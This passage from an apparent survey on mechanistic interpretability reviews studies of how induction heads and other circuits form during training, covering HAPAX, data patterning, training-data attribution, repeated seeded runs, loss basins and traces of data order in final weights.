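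A network may also learn the task through a different mechanism when a component is altered. Singh and colleagues left all the second-layer heads active but fixed one head's attention at settings ranging from only the correct label to only the wrong one. As the fixed attention became less accurate, smooth learning slowed. When the head attended equally to both labels, the usual phase change returned because the network used its other heads. But when the head attended only to the wrong label, learning became smooth again because the network learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one.

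Ordinary training with more than two labels doesn't produce this circuit, perhaps because imperfect versions of it work poorly. An experimenter who checked only accuracy might think the usual circuit had formed despite the bad attention pattern. Successful training without a component shows that the ability can develop without it, but finding out whether the same circuit developed requires analyzing the new network.

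Varying the strength of an intervention helps with both problems, since a change that appears only at extreme strengths may be a side effect. Another approach is to make the component easier to remove. Barez and colleagues describe gradient routing, which restricts which weights training can update for chosen concepts, so that the computation for those concepts forms in a designated region. Removing that region should then do less damage elsewhere. However, the technique also changes how the circuit forms, so it is more useful for controlling a model than for learning how circuits formed in an ordinary one.

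Tests of timing also need a fair comparison. Barez and colleagues recommend forked runs, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint and change a single factor. Continuations forked early in training can settle in different basins of the loss even if they differ only in random noise, such as the order of the examples. Those forked later usually reach weights connected by a straight path of low loss. If the fork came early, a difference between one suppressed continuation and one ordinary continuation is therefore weak evidence, because two ordinary continuations might have differed just as much.

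## Changing the data or the loss to prevent a circuit from forming

An experimenter can also change what training rewards instead of clamping the network's components. If copying an earlier passage never lowers the loss, gradient descent does not push the network toward an induction circuit. All the heads can still learn, so the network may use them for something else.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) turned to this approach in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* after failing to suppress induction heads directly. They first penalized the heads' characteristic attention pattern on ordinary training text. This weakened the pattern, but the model still learned to copy random sequences because its heads read the same information from a neighbouring position. They then reset a head to random weights whenever its attention looked too much like induction. A model with 160 million parameters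 trained this way formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Copying still lowered the loss in both experiments, so training kept producing ways to copy.

### Training without a reward for copying

Their solution, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The loss excludes a token if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context window. In A B C A B C, the loss excludes the second B and the second C but includes the second A, because the pair C A is new and induction could not have predicted that A. The excluded tokens remain in the model's input.

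Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with HAPAX, using the settings and default random seed of the Pythia models. Each run lasted 19,900 steps and covered 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of these tokens from the loss, which left about 28.5 billion.

To measure copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and checked whether the model predicted the missing one. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. They also computed each head's prefix-matching score, the share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head should copy. Of the 128 heads in the ordinary model, 12 reached a score above 80% at some point, most of them in a burst early in training. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps.

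The HAPAX model might have copied badly only because it learned from fewer tokens. To test this, the researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens in each context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, its copying accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX therefore copied badly because of which tokens it ignored, not how many. The researchers ran this control only for the first 5,000 steps, which include the period when copying normally appears.

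However, HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. A token counts towards the loss only if the pair it forms with the preceding token is new to the context, so copying what followed the preceding token earlier in the text always gives the wrong answer. Consistent with this, the model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on, and six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. The rule also excludes common pairs such as "of the" from the loss after their first appearance in a context, although predicting these doesn't require copying.

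### Learning from examples when the answer is new

Yin and Steinhardt had seen induction-like heads turn into function-vector heads, so Şahin and colleagues wanted to know whether other kinds of in-context learning need the burst of induction heads. They used 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". The prompts in the experiment each contained five examples.

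Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples and a model can do well by copying from them. The researchers therefore ran a second version, in which none of the examples had the same answer as the question. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Type of task (number) | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
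|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classification of passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard version, the two models do about equally well overall. When the answer is excluded, HAPAX is clearly ahead, doing significantly better on 26 tasks and worse on two. Both models began to improve on this version at about the same time.

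HAPAX's lead in the last two columns probably overstates its ability, because a model that has learned not to repeat itself has an advantage when the right answer is never among the examples. In a larger pair of models (2.8 billion parameters), HAPAX judged the sentiment of a passage correctly 86.7% of the time when the answer was excluded, but only 28.8% in the standard version. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", as is usual for this task, guessing would give 50%, and in that case the model was mostly avoiding the label it had just read rather than judging sentiment.

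The tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation are better evidence, because excluding the answer hardly changes either model's score. HAPAX did at least as well as the ordinary model on these tasks. Its low score on the standard version of passage classification can be explained by how much that version rewards copying, since the ordinary model's accuracy falls from 39.2% to 4.7% once it can't repeat a label from the examples.

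HAPAX reduced performance on tasks that require copying. The HAPAX model had 17.1% accuracy at choosing the first of five listed words, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs that resembled earlier ones, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens and lowered copying accuracy by 89%. Average accuracy fell to 10.9% on the standard version of the abstractive tasks and 12.8% on the version with the answer excluded. This fall is hard to interpret because the rule removed more than half of the training signal, much of it unrelated to copying. The model still named the right capital 29.1% of the time, about as often as the ordinary model (29.6%).

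### What the token-loss difference measures

Şahin and colleagues also tracked "token-loss difference", their name for Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which is the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. It rises suddenly in the ordinary model, as before, but gets worse during training in the HAPAX model, even though that model learns the abstractive tasks.

They then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models' curves were statistically indistinguishable. The original measure therefore mainly tracks copying. This makes sense because nearly a third of the tokens complete a repeated pair, and the 500th token has about ten times as many earlier pairs to match as the 50th.

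So when induction heads and the token-loss difference change together, this mainly shows that copying circuits are linked to copying. Likewise, the improvement of one-layer models on this measure in the smeared-key experiment is good evidence that smeared keys help a model copy, but weaker evidence about abilities such as answering "Cairo".

### The copying that remained

HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. The model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random sequences, and one of its heads matched prefixes strongly. Şahin and colleagues considered whether previous-token heads could explain why some prefix matching survived. These heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so they develop even when training does not reward copying. Later heads may then match prefixes simply because previous-token information is available.

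They tested this by patching, which means inserting activations from one model into another. They took the output of one layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer contained a strong previous-token head but neither it nor any earlier layer had a strong induction head. They then inserted this output into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after patching were also among the top five in the finished ordinary model, and two of the top three in the finished HAPAX model also rose in this test. Some of the remaining prefix matching therefore seems to come from the random starting weights, but they can't account for all of it, because the effect is small compared with a strong induction head's score of 0.8.

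Some copying remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out that abstractive learning needs a little induction. It does show that, under these training conditions, the ability can develop without the usual burst of strong induction heads.

The ordinary model may still have acquired the ability differently, since its function-vector heads could have developed from induction heads even though the HAPAX model's did not. Ablation suggests that the two trained models work differently. Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as the researchers ablated more previous-token heads. Someone who ablated only the ordinary model might conclude that the ability can't exist without those two heads.

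The main comparison uses one random seed, so its confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Şahin and colleagues also trained two more pairs of models with other seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. In these, 8 and 9 heads passed the 80% mark in the ordinary models, compared with 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models, and abstractive learning again began at about the same time in both models of each pair. Results from the 2.8-billion-parameter pair were also consistent with the main comparison, with standard accuracies of 23.0% for the ordinary model and 25.2% for HAPAX. Accuracy was low on many tasks in every model, so these results don't show how more demanding kinds of in-context learning develop.

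### Choosing data to get a chosen circuit

HAPAX uses a fixed rule to decide which tokens count. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead calculate which data would produce a desired change inside a model. Their method starts from what they call susceptibilities, which describe how a measured property of the network responds when some part of the data gets slightly more weight:

dμ = χ dh

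Here dh lists small changes in the weight of each kind of data, dμ lists the resulting changes in the network's structure, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Suppose one extra unit of weight on code strengthens structure 1 by 2 and doesn't change structure 2, while one unit on dialogue strengthens both by 1. To strengthen structure 2 by 1 without affecting structure 1, we could raise the weight of dialogue by 1 and lower that of code by 0.5. Patterning solves this problem for many kinds of data at once and finds the smallest change in the weights that produces the desired change in structure.

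Wang and Murfet estimate the table by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones and recording how the loss on a given token varies with the overall loss as one head's weights change. In a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, one pattern in the table linked the induction circuit to tokens that complete repeated sequences. They then trained new models in which those tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four random seeds for each setting.

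At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and ended up stronger, and the models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way. A weight of 0 also affected how the models handled parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

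The two-weight network shows why a lower weight may only delay a circuit. If the data that reward the circuit have weight w, the equations become

a′ = wb(1 − ab)

b′ = wa(1 − ab)

so everything happens w times as fast. Starting from 0.01, the output reaches 0.5 at t = 4.6 when w is 1, at 2.3 when w is 2, and at 1.2 when w is 4. With w = 0.1 it takes until t = 46, but the output still ends at 1. Only w = 0 prevents the circuit altogether. A short experiment can't tell these last two cases apart.

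#### Switching between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet also used patterning where removing a reward would not help, because two algorithms earn the same reward. They trained transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets of each kind. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, since only a network that checks the nesting rejects them.

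Networks trained on the original data rejected the test strings 31% of the time on average, and most of these networks had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added correctly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end to the training data. Both methods reject the added strings, so adding them gives neither method an advantage in accuracy. Yet all 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and they rejected the test strings only 0.4% of the time on average.

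They had chosen these strings using the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. Their method relies on a theory that training is more likely to reach the less tightly constrained of two equally accurate solutions. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and gradient descent is only hypothesised to behave similarly. As intended, the added strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution.

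A second set of strings was meant to do the reverse, and it did move networks towards nesting, with an average of 49.7% on the test. The strings were supposed to do this by raising the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting solution's more. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated it.

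### How much repetition induction heads need

Aoyama and colleagues looked for the least repetition in training text that still produces induction heads. They described repetition by its frequency, which is how often a text returns to an earlier token, as in A B … A, and its reliability, which is how often B then follows again. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English, varied both numbers, and trained 60 small two-layer models on it.

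Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which roughly follows

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If a tenth of the tokens are returns, B has to follow about 37% of the time, and if only a hundredth are, about 89% of the time. Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but only the second kind produces induction heads. In the first kind, a head that copied would usually be wrong.

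Near the boundary, other properties of the text also matter. In fully synthetic data with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when both a few tokens were very common, as in natural language, and tokens fell into categories whose members had similar neighbours. When each token was independent of the one before it except for the repetition, even very frequent and reliable repetition didn't produce the usual attention pattern, though other measures showed some signs of induction.

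The two-weight network can also have a boundary. With weight decay λ, equal weights near zero grow only if w is greater than λ, because otherwise decay shrinks them faster than the data strengthen them. A simpler possibility is that models just below the boundary would have developed induction heads with more training, since all of these models trained for a fixed number of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their boundary to the results and didn't test either explanation.

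In natural text, increasing the share of passages that contain repeated pairs made induction heads strengthen faster once they had appeared, and end up stronger. It did not significantly change when they appeared, which depended on how much text went into each training step. By the study's equation, doubling the number of texts per step raises the number of tokens needed for induction heads to appear by about 55%, and doubling the length of each text raises it by about 30%. Experiments that change the data therefore have to keep the number and length of texts per step the same, or the timing may shift for reasons unrelated to the data.

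### Tracing heads back to training examples

The experiments above change whole categories of data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, look for the individual training examples that helped to form a particular head. They use influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more. The influence of a training example z is

−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

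The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the loss on z rises most steeply. The matrix H describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and −H⁻¹∇L(z) is roughly how the weights would change if z had slightly more weight in the training loss. Multiplying by ∇f gives the resulting change in f. In most earlier work, f was the loss on some test text. Here f measures how well one head performs its function, and the calculation covers only that head's weights.

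For induction heads in Pythia models, the most influential examples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX, program code and meaningless repeated strings. In the smallest model, the top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Influence functions are approximations, and their derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which isn't true partway through training. Chen, Luo and Pan therefore checked the results by retraining four models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. Ignoring the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, while repeating those examples sped it up. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random examples made little difference.

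They describe this as evidence that the examples are necessary and sufficient for the heads to develop, but "necessary" is too strong, because the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. Induction scores rose appreciably even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples. As they say, whether the heads eventually form depends on the training data as a whole, and the influential examples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. In the two-weight network, this corresponds to lowering w, but not to zero.

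In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads in these experiments, which Chen, Luo and Pan present as direct causal evidence of a link between them. But they changed the data, not the heads. Repetitive text might strengthen induction heads and separately improve in-context learning, without either causing the other. HAPAX shows that the two don't always change together, at least for tasks with new answers.

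### Two questions about a training example

As Biderman and colleagues point out, asking how much a model's induction circuit depends on one XML file could mean two things. It could mean asking what would happen on average if developers reshuffled the data, left out the file and trained again. Or it could mean asking how much the file affected this particular model in the run that actually took place. The answers can differ because data that come late in training have more influence. If the file came near the end, it may have affected this model a lot, even if it would make little difference on average across reshuffled runs. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions.

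Removing an example can fail to reveal what it contributed, even when everything else about the run stays fixed. Suppose ten equally useful groups of examples reward the circuit in the two-weight network. Without one of them, w falls from 1 to 0.9, and the output reaches 0.5 at t = 5.1 instead of 4.6 but still ends at 1. Removing the group makes no difference to the finished circuit, although in the original run the group supplied a tenth of every update that built it. Redundant heads cause the same problem for ablation.

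Real training data contain a lot of this redundancy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on a benchmark where the responsible examples are known, and finds that the methods perform worse when the data contain repetition or distracting examples.

The type of change also matters. Matlin and colleagues distinguish removing an example, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing part of the data, and they warn that an estimate for one of these doesn't apply to the others. In an experiment they describe on toxic language, removing the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while acting on individual tokens during training reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. They also distinguish the data's past contribution from its future value, because data that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has it,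 and data that had no effect earlier may become useful once the model has learned something else.

Checking a claim about retraining requires many runs because results vary with the random seed, even on the same data. The standard test retrains a model on many subsets of the data, with several seeds for each, and compares the average results with the predictions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) gets equally accurate results with a half to a fifth as many runs by correcting for the variation between seeds. The paper demonstrates this on small models. For large language models, even a few full retraining runs usually cost too much.

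## Inference without checkpoints: repeated runs and traces in the final weights

Most released models come as one set of final weights, without checkpoints or training data. Researchers studying how a circuit in such a model formed can't ablate the circuit at earlier stages of training or repeat the training with something changed. They can still train many comparable models to see how such circuits usually form, or search the final weights for traces of earlier stages.

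### What repeats from run to run

A random seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Researchers can repeat a run with different seeds to separate what the setup regularly produces from what happened by chance in one run.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, represents ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They used nine versions of the model trained with different seeds, and 154 checkpoints of each. They compared the model's internal vectors for the ambiguous word in each pair of sentences, and measured how well the distances between them matched human ratings of how related the two meanings are. They also looked for attention heads that attend from "lamb" to the word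 that settles its meaning, here "marinated" or "friendly".

In all nine versions, the match with human ratings changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. But the head that attended most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the versions and in layer 4 in the others. Someone with only the final weights of a tenth version could therefore reasonably guess when such a head developed, but not where it is.

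Nine runs support only a modest generalisation. Even if 28% of all runs departed from the usual timing, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that all nine followed it. What these heads do is also uncertain. In the original sentences, the informative word comes directly before the noun, and in the main version of this small model the attention was sensitive to that word's position. The heads may therefore be closer to previous-token heads than to a mechanism for resolving ambiguity.

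### Runs that end in different basins

The text classifiers in Saphra's example come from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). They all started from the same pretrained BERT model, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final, classifying layer. In one task, they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some classifiers relied on shared words, so they tended to accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat".

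The researchers tested whether two models lie in the same basin by computing the loss at points along the straight line between their weights. They often found a barrier of higher loss between models with different strategies, but tended to find none between models with similar strategies.

The two-weight network also has two basins, because its output is 1 when a and b are both 1 and when they are both −1. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero and the loss is 1/2. Halfway between (1, 1) and the other solution from earlier, (1.27, 0.79), the loss is only about 0.0001.

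In this network, the basin is itself a trace of the past. Adding the two rates of change gives

(a + b)′ = (a + b)(1 − ab)

so a + b never changes sign under gradient flow. If both final weights are positive, a + b must have been positive at the start. Weight decay only changes the last factor to (1 − ab − λ), so this clue survives it, unlike the conserved difference a² − b². But the clue is coarse. Runs that start with only a, with only b, or with two tiny equal weights all end in the same basin, although their parts formed in different orders.

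Finished models can also form clusters without lying in separate basins. Suppose someone stops some runs of the two-weight network at t = 2.3 and others at t = 6.9. Their outputs cluster around 0.01 and 0.99, but the networks near 0.01 are just at an earlier stage of training. In The Gradient, Saphra describes having to rule this out for the classifiers. In the two-weight example, the lack of a barrier between the clusters would show that they aren't in separate basins. In a large network, a barrier on the straight line between two models doesn't prove that they are, because training can follow a curved path around it.

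Juneja and colleagues needed checkpoints to confirm that runs could become trapped. Among classifiers that detect duplicate questions, those that drifted to the better cluster had been near the boundary, so the final position of a model near the boundary may partly depend on when its training stopped.

### A marker that predicts a rule without supporting it

Comparing many runs can also link a visible feature of a finished model to what the model learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 270 small transformers trained on a bracket task like Wang and Murfet's, where counting and checking the nesting both fit the training data. The models covered 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay, each trained with five sets of starting weights and three data orders.

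All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string. The researchers used only the models' attention on such strings to try to predict which rule each model would follow on test strings where the two rules give different answers.

Their marker was a head whose attention separates positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point from all other positions. In "())(", only the third position has more closing brackets than opening ones up to that point. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

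Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. Some models with these heads then got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but others got better. In the models that improved, the attention had been interfering with the rule it predicted. The researchers suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A structure can therefore be a reliable sign of what a model learned without helping the model apply it.

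#### A possible leftover from early training

Some of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the test strings. They accepted exactly the strings that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would be right on only 75% of familiar strings, so the models must have been using a more accurate method for those.

Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is vestigial. On this account, the model relied on it early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar kinds of string. Two findings support this:

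- Many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have passed through a stage in which they treated the test strings in this way.
- The shortcut survived in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, and in none of the 60 trained with it.

If the explanation is right, a finished model's answers to unusual inputs can show traces of an earlier stage of training that don't appear in its ordinary behaviour. But the researchers didn't isolate the circuit responsible, and they needed checkpoints to tell that the shortcut came from early training. Someone with only one of the 18 finished models would see an odd pattern in its answers but couldn't tell when it arose.

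### From many runs to one model

Suppose researchers train 100 small models and find that the previous-token head forms first in 80 of them and the induction head in 20. They could reasonably estimate an 80% chance that the previous-token head formed first in another model trained the same way. This estimate describes how the circuit typically forms, and the order in that particular model may have been the less common one.

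The final weights can sharpen the estimate if some visible feature goes with one of the histories:

| Layer of the induction head in the finished model | Previous-token head formed first | Induction head formed first | Share with the previous-token head first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 60 runs | 5 runs | 92% |
| Layer 4 | 20 runs | 15 runs | 57% |

These invented figures illustrate how a finished model can contain evidence about its training history. A researcher has to learn to interpret that evidence from runs whose history is known, and even then can only estimate how probable a given history is.

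Biderman and colleagues point out that a study looking for what models with different seeds have in common implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. That is sensible for a general theory of training, but those details may be the answer to a question about one model's past.

The comparison also fails if the repeated runs differ from the original in a way that matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, no one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models favoured it more than three-layer models did. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. A pattern found in small models may therefore not hold for a large released model whose training settings are secret.

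### Traces of the order of the data

Final weights preserve some information about the order in which a model saw its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned an open Llama model with 1 billion parameters on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. Each person appeared in only one set, under a made-up alias. They then asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as what it means, and recorded the model's activations.

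When the researchers averaged the activations for each set, the six averages lay along a single direction in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not seen (guessing would give 50%). After 30 more training passes through all six sets mixed together, the accuracy was still about 63%. In a version with two sets, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to report which set an alias came from, and it answered correctly for 79.8% of new aliases. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal.

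The signal depends on more than when the model first learned something. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the most recent position, and the order of other sets sometimes reversed. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of 5 also made that set look more recent. The model kept much less information about individual questions. When every person appeared in two stages with different questions in each, probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even this information.

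Ordinary pretraining leaves a much fainter trace. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. For up to a million 64-token passages, they compared the probability a model gave each passage with when the model had trained on it. Models gave slightly higher probabilities to passages they had trained on later, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1.

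A correlation of 0.01 accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variation between passages, so it is almost useless for working out when the model saw any particular passage. But over a million passages, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.001, so 0.01 is clear evidence of an overall trend. For one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training.

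The result seems to conflict with an earlier one. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, reports that memorised sequences were spread evenly over training, and concludes that training order has little effect on memorisation. Both findings can be right, because a slight rise in the probability of later passages may not noticeably change how many of them the model can reproduce.

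Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their method to test whether one model derives from another, but it also revealed a probable error in the documentation for one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The documentation says that the training data had duplicates removed, yet a test based on the order of the data gave strong evidence that the model was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The researchers could infer this part of the model's history from its final weights only because they had both versions of the data in their training order.

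#### Why data order is not circuit history

Even a complete record of the data order would not be enough to establish a circuit's history. The two-weight network has only one training example, so it has no data order to recover, yet a can form before b, after it or together with it. Larger networks also depend on their starting weights, which seem to account for some of the remaining prefix matching in the HAPAX model. Li and colleagues found that starting weights and data order about equally affected which rule a model learned. In the most extreme case, changing only one of them altered accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

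Developers also usually shuffle pretraining data, so repetitive text that induction helps predict appears throughout training. Knowing that one XML file came before another doesn't show when the induction circuit formed. The data order would be most useful for repeating the run, which would also require the starting weights, the exact settings and the rest of the training procedure.

### When several circuits fit

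Researchers have to specify a circuit before they can ask how it formed, but the finished network may not determine which circuit to choose. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subnetwork by itself, and they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

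They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR:

- A or B is 1, but not both.
- A is 1 and B is not, or B is 1 and A is not.

Researchers tested whether the network used either of two algorithms by setting neurons to the values that stood for an algorithm's intermediate steps and checking whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to neurons.

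The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings but did not remove the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

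These networks are very small, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be less serious in language models, though they think this would need to be shown. The 85 circuits also can't be 85 separate mechanisms, since they are all drawn from the same six hidden neurons. The test for a circuit was a kind of keep-only ablation, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. Requiring each circuit to be necessary as well would shorten the list, but where two circuits back each other up, that requirement could exclude both.

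The date a researcher gives for a circuit's formation can depend on which heads they include in it. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, either Head 3 or the group of seven other heads in its layer is almost enough for the task by itself, and Head 3 formed first. A researcher who studies the circuit with Head 3 will therefore give an earlier date than one who studies the circuit without it, and both can be right. Checkpoints record how all these heads changed, but researchers still have to decide which heads to count as the circuit.

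Identifying which algorithm a network learned can be even harder. Unlike the two bracket rules, the two XOR algorithms agree on every possible input, and both passed the test on the network's internal values. By those criteria, there is no fact about which of them the network learned.
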